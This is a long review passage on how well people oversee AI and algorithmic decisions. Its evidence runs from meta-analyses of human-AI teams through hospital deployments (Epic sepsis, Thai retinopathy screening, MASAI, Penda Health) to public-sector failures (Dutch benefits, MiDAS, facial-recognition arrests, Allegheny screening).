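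Human-AI teams looked more promising for creating content than for making decisions, but the average gain in creating content was small enough that it could be due to chance. Dividing the work might also help, but only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. In over 95% of the experiments, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

The −0.23 does not settle whether human oversight is worthwhile. Results varied enormously between experiments, and the participants ranged from doctors to online workers. Average accuracy also counts every mistake equally, whereas a hospital might accept a slightly lower average if a human reviewer prevented the few fatal errors. Relying on whichever is more accurate alone, the human or the AI, also requires knowing in advance which one that is, and in the heart-sound study this changed after the first ten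 recordings. The +0.64 may be too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that researchers were more likely to publish studies in which AI helped people.

### Do explanations help?

The evidence that explanations help people tell which AI outputs to doubt is disappointing. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference on average. In the intensive-care study, adding annotations to a prediction barely changed people's ratings, even when the data did not support the prediction. Rayo said that the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also cites Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that explanations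 made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors.

Citations should be easier to check than an AI's account of its own reasoning, and CORA's citations helped indicate whether its answers were right. When most reviewing physicians judged that at least one source supported its answer, CORA was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they found no support. It was therefore sensible for physicians to give weight to apparent support from a source. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians who had been right kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when no source seemed to support it.

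The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random. A physician who already doubted their answer may have read the source more generously, so the citation may not have caused the whole difference. Still, the result suggests that physicians were checking whether the source agreed with CORA, which is easier than checking whether CORA had answered the question correctly.

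*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) offers a more hopeful reading of the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. Only 10 of them included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. In experiments with explanations but no such feedback, human-AI teams did clearly worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, teams did better on average (*g* = +0.30), although the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48, which includes zero. Explanations may become useful once people have seen which kinds come with wrong answers. None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, however, so other differences between the studies could account for the pattern.

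### From the laboratory to daily work

Many participants in these experiments were still learning, so the results may not apply to experienced professionals. Students made up 97% of the intensive-care sample. The heart-sound study calls its participants physicians, but 18 of the 48 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors. This objection applies less to the dermatology study and to the study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the wrongly labelled images wrong. Experience probably helps, but the aneurysm study's finding that it gives complete protection is based on only a few readers.

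Another concern is that the heart-sound and mammography AIs were simulated, and participants may have trusted them more because researchers had vouched for them. But *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes similar research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. CORA was a working system, and its mistakes also misled people.

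The AI's errors were also far more frequent than a hospital would tolerate, affecting 30% of the test mammograms and half of the heart sounds. This exaggerates the total harm. If an AI gave the wrong category for 10 of 1,000 mammograms, and very experienced radiologists behaved as they did in the experiment, they would misrate five or six of those 10. But frequent errors should be easier to notice than rare ones, and they give people less reason to become complacent. People could therefore catch a smaller share of errors in daily work than in the laboratory.

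The same goes for the abrupt failure in the heart-sound study. An AI that goes from 90% to 0% within 40 recordings should be easy to notice, while one in clinical use might get worse only for one group of patients or after a change of scanner. On the other hand, the participants had only a recording, images of the sound and a few basic details about the patient. A doctor on a ward can examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, and may find out within hours that the AI was wrong. The blocks also always came in the same order, so tiredness may explain part of the decline.

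For the results to carry over, working conditions would have to resemble the experiments in a few respects. Staff would need to see the AI's conclusion before making their final decision, with no quick way to check it and little feedback afterwards on whether it was right. The errors would also have to occur in cases that staff could have judged correctly by themselves, since otherwise following the AI wouldn't make their decisions any worse. Screening programmes that learn of a missed cancer years later fit the feedback condition well. They fit the checking condition less well when the AI marks a spot that a radiologist can inspect in seconds, and a large Swedish trial of AI in routine breast screening did find more cancers. These experiments can't show how often professionals catch errors that occur once in several hundred cases. A hospital would have to measure that on its own staff, for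 example by planting known errors in their ordinary work.

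## What happened when hospitals and clinics used AI every day?

Daily hospital work brings problems that experiments with prepared cases leave out. A photograph may be too dark for the software to read, or the patient may leave the room before the advice arrives. Staff may also receive so many needless warnings that they start to ignore the useful ones, a problem called alert fatigue. The Therac-25 operator's habit of pressing "proceed" was an early case of this.

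### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is a leading cause of death in US hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software runs in many US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. When the score passes a threshold, the software alerts a nurse or doctor, who decides whether to examine the patient, order tests or start treatment. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

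*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), by researchers at the University of Michigan, compared the model's scores with patient outcomes in 38,455 stays at the university's hospital. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. At the threshold the researchers examined, the model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67%, even though it flagged 18% of all stays. Patients had sepsis in only 12% of the flagged stays.

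Most of the correct alerts were also for patients whom doctors were already treating in time. Of the 6,971 hospital stays the model flagged, only 183 involved patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment was late.

One possible reason is that the model used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the score could rise because the doctor had noticed the problem.

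*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a study of two county emergency departments, found that the model caught too few real sepsis cases to be useful. The study also concluded that random alerts would have had similar specificity, which is the share of patients without sepsis for whom the model gives no alert. This finding is less serious, because any alert that rarely goes off has high specificity.

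The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* points out that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff don't have the time or beds to act on them.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It addressed earlier criticisms of the method and replaced the original statistical formula with a more flexible machine-learning model. Each hospital could also adjust the model to its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. They set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, and ran the old version silently for comparison. The share of flagged patients who developed sepsis rose from 7–14% with the old version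 to 13–26% with the new one.

That is a clear improvement, but most alerts are still false because sepsis is rare. At Michigan, about 41 of every 1,000 patients in the analysis developed it, and the new model was silent for 83% of the others. It would therefore flag

0.60 × 41 ≈ 25 patients with sepsis, and 0.17 × 959 ≈ 163 without it.

Only 13% of those alerts are correct. The model also can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. The analysis therefore excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, so the model caught roughly 42% of all cases there (0.60 × 0.70).

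If staff responded to every high score and not just each patient's first, the burden would grow to 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* similarly reports about 24 false alerts for each true one. Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts by silencing repeats for eight hours, but this doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

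By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the new version saves lives.

### Retinopathy screening in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is retinal damage that can cause blindness if untreated. In the Thai clinics where Google tested its screening system, nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the images to an eye specialist, often in batches covering several weeks. The specialist typically replied one to two weeks later, and the whole process could take up to 10 weeks, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. Google's system was supposed to give the nurse an answer in 10 minutes.

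Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 of these clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. The system had been trained on high-quality images and rejected any that fell below a quality threshold. Nurses often took photographs in poor light while working through dozens of patients an hour. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to the MIT Technology Review article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*.

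Refusing to grade a poor image is sensible, since a patient wrongly given the all-clear could lose their sight. But staff told patients with rejected images to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or time off work. Nurses sometimes thought a rejected image showed a healthy eye, and wasted time retaking or editing images to get them accepted. Several had hoped the AI would help them convince doctors who, as one nurse told Beede and colleagues, "don't believe us."

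The system also had to upload each image over the internet. At one clinic with a slow connection, a nurse said that people had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that staff could screen only 10 of them in the first two hours.

The model was accurate when it had a usable picture. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a later study of 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary-care sites, found that it detected the disease about as well as retina specialists. The study excluded anyone whose eyes the staff could not photograph, so its accuracy figures give little information about the problem that had frustrated the nurses.

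### Mammography screening in Sweden

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish breast screening. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify which scans needed both. The software scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10. Scans that scored 10 went to two radiologists and the rest to one. The AI also marked suspicious spots for the radiologists, according to Lund University. Radiologists still decided which women to call back.

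The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. An earlier paper in *The Lancet Digital Health* (2025) reported the cancers found and the reading workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, those diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

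| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The programme found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading. This is the strongest result from these deployments because the comparison was randomised and the outcome includes cancers that screening missed.

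ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%. The trial doesn't establish that. It was designed to show that interval cancers were not meaningfully more common with AI, and it did. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

Screening with AI also found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed within two years. Radiologists may have caught some of them one screening round early, which could save lives, while others may never have harmed the woman. Interval cancers were less often aggressive or advanced in the AI group, which suggests at least some of the early detections mattered. Results from the next screening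 round would help show how many.

In the eye-tracking study, breast-screening readers missed far more cancers when the AI had not marked them. If this had happened on a large scale in MASAI, where most scans had only one reader, interval cancers should have increased, but they didn't. Countries where one radiologist already reads each scan shouldn't expect the same cut in workload, because they have no second reading to remove.

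### An AI that checks clinicians in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship, see most of the patients. Penda's AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their notes for mistakes, which reverses the usual arrangement of a person checking the AI's work.

In the first version, released in February 2024, officers had to click a button to ask for feedback. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. The second version runs automatically whenever an officer finishes a field in the patient's record, such as the symptoms, diagnosis or medication. It shows a green tick if it finds no concerns. For moderate concerns, it shows a yellow bell that the officer can ignore. For serious ones, it shows a red pop-up that the officer has to acknowledge before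 continuing, but can do so without changing the decision.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how Penda gave this version to half of its officers, chosen at random within each of 15 clinics, between January and April 2025. Penda had to fix several problems during testing and the first weeks of use:

- It had considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then officers had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change, so Penda moved the check earlier.
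- Red alerts appeared too often for missing details of the patient's history. Penda relaxed that threshold but kept red alerts for missing vital signs.
- The screen originally showed nothing when the AI had no concerns, so officers waited in case a warning was coming. The green tick told them to carry on.
- Responses slowed down once many officers were using the tool at the same time. Engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds.

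Penda also tracked how many visits ended with a red alert unresolved. It ran the tool silently for officers without access, so it could count the alerts they would have seen. At first, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended this way, so officers with the tool were often missing or ignoring its warnings. Penda then coached them, appointed enthusiastic colleagues as champions, and showed them how they ranked against their peers. The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

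To measure errors, 108 physicians rated records from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had used AI. The table gives results for March and April, after the initial adjustment period. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI (95% interval) | Approximate error rate, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% (21.9–40.5%) | 28% and 19% |
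| Choice of tests | 10.3% (1.0–18.8%) | 35% and 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9–24.2%) | 35% and 29% |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8–18.3%) | 57% and 49% |

The tool helped, but the physicians still found a treatment error in about half of the visits where officers had it. The physicians judged the visits from written notes, and officers with AI wrote longer ones, so some of the improvement may be better record-keeping. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis. Visits also took longer with AI, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

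### Did Penda's patients do better?

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate randomised trial at Penda that began days after that study ended. Among the 9,347 patients analysed, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those whose officers had AI and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

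The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, perhaps because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics; one clinic treated 23% of the AI patients and 9% of the others. The safest conclusion is that the tool had no large effect on recovery over two weeks, though a small benefit remains possible. Most of these patients recover whatever the officer prescribes, which leaves little room for improvement. Patients' reactions are an unreliable guide to the quality of care. In the earlier study, people who received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate medication (7.9% versus 12.3%).

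Experts reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Officers fully followed the advice in 19.5% of cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and ignored it in 23.2%. The experts thought the officers' responses were justified only 28% of the time. Too little trust was a more common problem here than the excessive trust that experiments with deliberately wrong advice test for. Penda added no incentives to use the tool during the trial, so the tool may have had less effect than it would have with continued coaching.

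The trial was too small to show whether the tool prevents rare but serious harm. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in deaths or hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Penda officer who heard a sign of a heart defect in an infant. She credits AI Consult and says she would have missed the sign on any other day. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. During the 2025 rollout, another infant with low oxygen died after the tool had generated several red alerts. The alerts were not reliably visible at that stage, and investigators could not tell whether the officer treating the infant had seen them.

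### Timing, false alarms and local tests

A deployment is safer if staff have a practical way to continue when the AI fails. Penda's officers could carry on if AI Consult was slow or unhelpful, and a Swedish radiologist could read a mammogram without the AI's marks. In the Thai clinics, the decision about the patient depended on the AI reading the photograph, so a rejected image or a slow connection held up the visit. Sending rejected images to the specialists who used to read them might have spared some patients a journey, although some images may have been too poor for anyone to read.

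The number of alerts matters less than the share that deserve a response. Penda's tool initially raised a red alert in nearly half of visits, far more often than the sepsis model flagged patients, but most of its advice was reasonable. A nurse who receives mostly false sepsis alerts learns that the next one is probably false too. MASAI largely avoided this problem because its AI directed work radiologists were already doing instead of interrupting other work.

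Local testing shows whether an AI suits a particular hospital's patients. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Epic's new model needed a threshold of 14 at Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases. All four health systems had adjusted the model to their own patients before using it, so Wong and colleagues could not say how well it works without that step.

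Tests on past records would not have revealed the dim rooms in Thailand or the slow responses in Nairobi. Penda's earlier tests missed the delays, and it discovered them by watching officers at work. Running a model silently on live patients, as Penda did for half its officers, would reveal slow responses and false alarms before anyone had to act on the model's output, but not how people would react to it.

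These deployments differed in too many ways for a comparison to prove which feature mattered most. Penda offers a better comparison because the clinics and the basic tool stayed the same. AI reduced treatment errors by 4.3% in the first month and by 12.7% after the fixes and coaching. But the uncertainty ranges overlap, and officers had more practice by then, so the improvement can't be credited to any one change.

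### Do clinicians lose skill when the AI is switched off?

Korom and colleagues believe that officers learned to avoid mistakes by using AI Consult. The share of visits in which the tool's first check raised a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among officers who saw the alerts, and stayed at 45–50% among the others. This is encouraging, but the officers still had the tool, so it doesn't show how they would perform after losing it.

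During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspected ones on the live video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using such AI at the end of 2021. It compared the colonoscopies that doctors there still performed without AI after that point with those from the three months before.

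Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before their clinics began using AI, and in 145 of 648 colonoscopies done without it afterwards (22.4%). The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, so the drop can't be due to beginners who had never learned to work without AI.

The drop in detection may still have causes other than deskilling. The study was observational, and patients or working conditions could have changed when the technology did. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, up from 795, and busier doctors may have searched less carefully. Even with AI, detection in the later period was 25.3%, below the original rate. If the AI was helping, either the doctors' own performance had fallen by more than the AI added, or the later patients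 had fewer adenomas to find. Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. The doctors may have kept the skill but searched less actively because they were used to waiting for the software to mark something.

The finding has not been clearly replicated. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a separate colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, interprets the study's data as a sign that doctors learn from long-term use of AI. A more convincing test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year or more and regularly measure how many adenomas both groups find without AI.

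## What happened when officials and police acted on algorithmic results?

Officials who decide about benefits, fraud or arrests often have only a file on someone they may never have met, whereas a doctor who doubts an AI's advice can usually examine the patient again. The officials' mistakes can deprive people of income or liberty, and correcting them may depend on the person affected finding out what went wrong and getting the authority to listen.

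### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an advance towards childcare costs and can later reclaim it. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to choose which applications to check. The model gave each application a risk score, and officials reviewed the ones with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials received no information about why an application had scored highly.

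An official in this position knows that something is supposedly wrong but not what to look for. The official can easily ask the parents for more documents but can't tell which one would answer the suspicion, so it is hard to clear them. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) warns more generally that people may "rubber stamp" a decision that software has prepared because they lack the time, context or skills to make their own, and that following the computer can also reduce their responsibility.

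The score depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled in 2020 that using nationality this way was unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and related violations.

Parents who objected often couldn't find out what they had done wrong, and some who asked for their files received pages that were mostly blacked out. The tax authority also treated small errors as grounds for reclaiming a whole year's benefit. A family that received €10,000 but could not prove it had paid €200 of its own share (illustrative figures) might have to repay all €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until 2019. In *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), a parliamentary committee concluded that the treatment of these parents had violated fundamental principles of the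 rule of law, and criticised parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned in January 2021.

The model was only part of the scandal. Many families came under suspicion because officials were investigating their childminding agency, and the authority stopped payments to whole groups of parents at once. The inquiries are therefore better evidence of how officials treated people under suspicion than of how often the scores were wrong.

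### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency went further and let software make many of the decisions. From October 2013 to August 2015, its MiDAS system could find a claimant guilty of fraud without anyone looking at the case. Two court opinions, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019) and *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), describe how this worked, partly on the basis of the claimants' allegations:

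1. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with their employers' records. If an employer reported earnings for a whole quarter, the software could spread them evenly over every week. Someone who earned $6,000 in six weeks and then lost their job would appear to have earned about $460 in each of the 13 weeks, including those for which they had truthfully reported nothing.
2. The system sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account that they no longer used. It asked whether they had intentionally given false information.
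3. If the claimant did not reply within ten days, or chose certain answers, the system issued a finding of fraud.
4. The agency demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take it from wages and tax refunds. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, but some learned of the finding only after that.

The agency reviewed 22,427 of the automatic findings and concluded that 93% did not involve fraud. Its final review, in 2017, covered about 40,000 automatic findings and concluded that 85% did not. The agency had no obvious reason to exaggerate its own errors, but some of these people may still have been overpaid through an honest mistake and owed money back.

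The final review also showed that 44% of about 22,600 other findings were wrong, even though staff had played some part in them. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the difference in error rates does not measure how much the staff helped. An accusation of fraud requires evidence of intent, which a mismatch between two records can't provide.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsafe at any AUC* that accidents can happen when every component follows its specification. MiDAS seems to be an example. Averaging earnings, sending a questionnaire and enforcing a deadline are each ordinary administrative steps, but MiDAS combined them so that failing to respond counted as proof of guilt.

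### Arrests after a face match

Police use facial recognition to compare a picture of an unknown suspect with a large collection of photographs. The software returns the people who look most similar, usually with a score. The culprit may not be in the collection, in which case every candidate is innocent.

In 2018 someone stole watches from a shop in Detroit. The Michigan State Police ran a still from the security video through facial recognition, which returned an old driving-licence photo of Robert Williams. They warned in their report that this was an investigative lead and not probable cause, the level of evidence that US police need for an arrest. A Detroit detective then put the photo in a lineup and showed the lineup to a security contractor, who picked Williams. She had watched the video but had not been in the shop. In January 2020 officers arrested Williams outside his home in front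 of his family, and he spent about 30 hours in custody.

Later cases differ in how much the police checked:

- In Reno, Nevada, in 2023, a casino's software identified Jason Killinger as a man it had banned. He was carrying several identity documents in his own name, including a driving licence with his photo. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that the officer phoned his supervisor, who told him to make the arrest and check Killinger's fingerprints. The officer suspected that Killinger had an accomplice at the state's licensing office.
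- A detective in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). His lawsuit says that the department's own policy treated matches only as leads.
- Police in Fargo, North Dakota, sought Angela Lipps for bank fraud although she lived in Tennessee and says she had never been to North Dakota. The officer had apparently compared the suspect's image with her social media accounts and driving-licence photo. She spent four months in a Tennessee jail before the authorities moved her to Fargo, as Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* describes. Her bank records showed her buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the fraud.
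- In Jacksonville, Florida, software gave Jalil Richardson as an 85% match for a man who had sold a stolen car. Richardson lived 400 miles away, and time cards showed that he had been at work. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) reports that he was in custody for 86 days and lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

Automation bias fits the Reno case especially well. The officer had strong evidence that the match was wrong, but he dismissed it by imagining a conspiracy. The software reportedly gave the match "100 percent certainty", which probably added to his confidence in it. In a deposition in January 2026 he took full responsibility for the arrest, according to Killinger's lawyers, although his supervisor had told him to make it and his department had no policy on facial recognition.

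A written policy may not be enough either. Discussing an earlier wrongful arrest in 2025, the Jacksonville sheriff said he would probably throw out anyone who brought him only a face match. His office denies that the match decided Richardson's case, but the only other investigative step Reason could identify was a photo lineup. In Osorio's case, a federal judge ruled in November 2026 that the Constitution forbids arrests based on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The ruling lets the lawsuit continue but does not settle the disputed facts.

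These people could object, but mostly while in custody. They also had to prove they had been elsewhere, even though the police could have looked for that evidence before arresting them.

### When a witness confirms the match

A photo lineup appears to be an independent check. Police normally suspect someone for reasons unrelated to their face, such as a fingerprint or a tip, and then ask whether a witness recognises them. An innocent suspect will probably look no more like the culprit than anyone else in the lineup.

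Facial recognition removes that protection, because the software picks people who look like the culprit. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) makes this argument in a lawsuit over the earlier Jacksonville case, quoted in Reason. It adds that police choose the other people in the lineup, known as fillers, for their similarity to the software's candidate rather than to the culprit. An innocent candidate may therefore look more like the culprit than anyone else in the lineup, and a truthful, careful witness could easily pick that person.

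An illustration shows how much evidence this can destroy. Suppose that half of all matches are correct, and that witnesses pick the culprit 60% of the time when the culprit is in the lineup. Suppose also that they pick an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time, but an innocent lookalike 40% of the time. If the witness picks the suspect, the chance that the suspect is guilty is

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 86%

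for an ordinary suspect, and

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 60%

for one whom the software chose. In the second case, the identification has raised the probability of guilt only from 50% to 60%, but a detective or judge may regard it as strong confirmation. In Radpour's terms, the witness's errors are correlated with the machine's.

The Fargo officer's comparison with a licence photo had the same weakness, since it also relied on two faces looking alike. Time cards, bank records and phone locations are much better checks because they don't depend on facial resemblance. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* proposes a useful test, which is to ask what reliable evidence would still connect the person to the crime without the software's suggestion. It notes that Detroit's 2024 settlement with Williams requires independent evidence before police seek a warrant.

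### How often are face matches wrong?

By June 2026, the ACLU had counted at least 15 people in the United States whom police had wrongly arrested since 2019 after a false facial recognition match. The count includes only cases that became public. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many searches police ran and how many arrests followed.

Better figures exist for live systems, which scan passers-by for people on a watchlist. In a 2026 trial, police in Western Australia scanned more than 905,000 faces and received 209 alerts, eight of them incorrect. The police reported an error rate of 0.0009%, according to Eurasia Review. That is correct as a share of faces scanned, but an officer responding to an alert needs to know the share of alerts that are wrong, which was 3.8%. The Patriot system's two error rates differed in a similar way.

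A 3.8% error rate would be quite good for a lead that an officer then checks. Britain's Home Office reported that live facial recognition helped London's Metropolitan Police locate people in cases associated with 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, though not every arrest was necessarily justified. These results don't carry over to the American cases, in which police used sometimes grainy images to search for an unknown person.

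### Screeners who overrode the score

Officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did considerably better. When someone calls the county's child-welfare hotline, a screener decides whether to send a social worker to investigate the family. Since August 2016, a statistical tool has scored most of these cases from 1 to 20, using government records about the people involved. If the tool predicts a high enough risk that the child will be taken into care, the case becomes a "mandatory" investigation, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

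The county later discovered that some of the scores were wrong because database queries were returning zeros for parts of a family's history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Their data covered 11,802 cases from before and after the tool's introduction.

| What the screener saw | Share of cases investigated |
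|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15 that was too low | almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 that was correct or too high | about 30% |
| "Mandatory" label, all cases | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label that should not have appeared | 57% |

The first two rows differ, so the screeners did not follow the scores blindly. They did not ignore the tool either. After its introduction, the share of truly high-scoring cases that they investigated rose from 58% to 71%, while the share of all cases that they investigated stayed at around 45%.

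The screeners were much better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. In most score ranges, they investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families with correct ones. The exception was the highest range, where they held back more often but still investigated most families whose "mandatory" label was a mistake. Screeners probably fear a wrongly low score most because it can leave a child in danger. But an unnecessary investigation also harms a family, and the screeners' review gave little protection against it.

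The recalculated score is only a prediction, so a decision that agrees with it can still be wrong. The decisions of social workers who visited the families are better evidence. Among the investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a child-welfare case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the screeners' success. They had heard the call, and they could look up the correct records in the same data system that was feeding zeros to the tool. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. They were also free to disagree with it, although they needed a supervisor's approval to close a "mandatory" case. A screener could correct for a wrong score without noticing the error, simply by looking at the family's history and forming an opinion.

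The study could not test these explanations because it examined past decisions. Independent information and freedom to disagree are still the most plausible ones, since the Dutch officials lacked independent information and MiDAS cases often had no official who could disagree. Experience may matter too. If it does, the county's results could worsen as it hires screeners who have never worked without a score. Bainbridge had earlier raised the same concern about the second generation of operators.

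### Following the advice that fits a stereotype

An official who is free to disagree with a machine may do so unfairly. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) call one form of this selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person concerned. Their paper, *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested for it. Participants had to decide on teachers' contracts. They saw a prediction of each teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that contradicted it.

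The first experiment, with 605 participants, tested for automation bias and found none, as people followed the algorithm no more than they followed the human expert. This does not rule out that people may defer too much to both. In one experiment that Sánchez cites, bad advice from either source misled physicians about equally.

The second experiment, with 904 participants, also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

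The third experiment repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the childcare-benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. Alternatively, civil servants may always have differed from the earlier participants, or the effect may be weaker than it appeared in the second experiment. With one positive result and one null result, selective adherence is a plausible risk that organisations should check for in their own decisions.

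De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study by Alex Albright of Kentucky bail decisions made with a risk score. Judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which contributed to a wider racial gap in detention after the tool was introduced. In Allegheny County, by contrast, the racial gap in investigations did not widen, as the share of cases that screeners investigated fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children.

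### How a risk score changes the decision itself

The computer scientists Ben Green and Yiling Chen ran a series of online experiments on bail and loan decisions. In the earliest, reported in *Disparate Interactions*, members of the public predicted whether defendants would miss their trial or be arrested again if released. Some saw an algorithm's prediction, which made them more accurate, but they still did worse than the algorithm alone. They couldn't tell how accurate they or the algorithm had been. In response to the algorithm, they also raised their risk estimates more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white ones.

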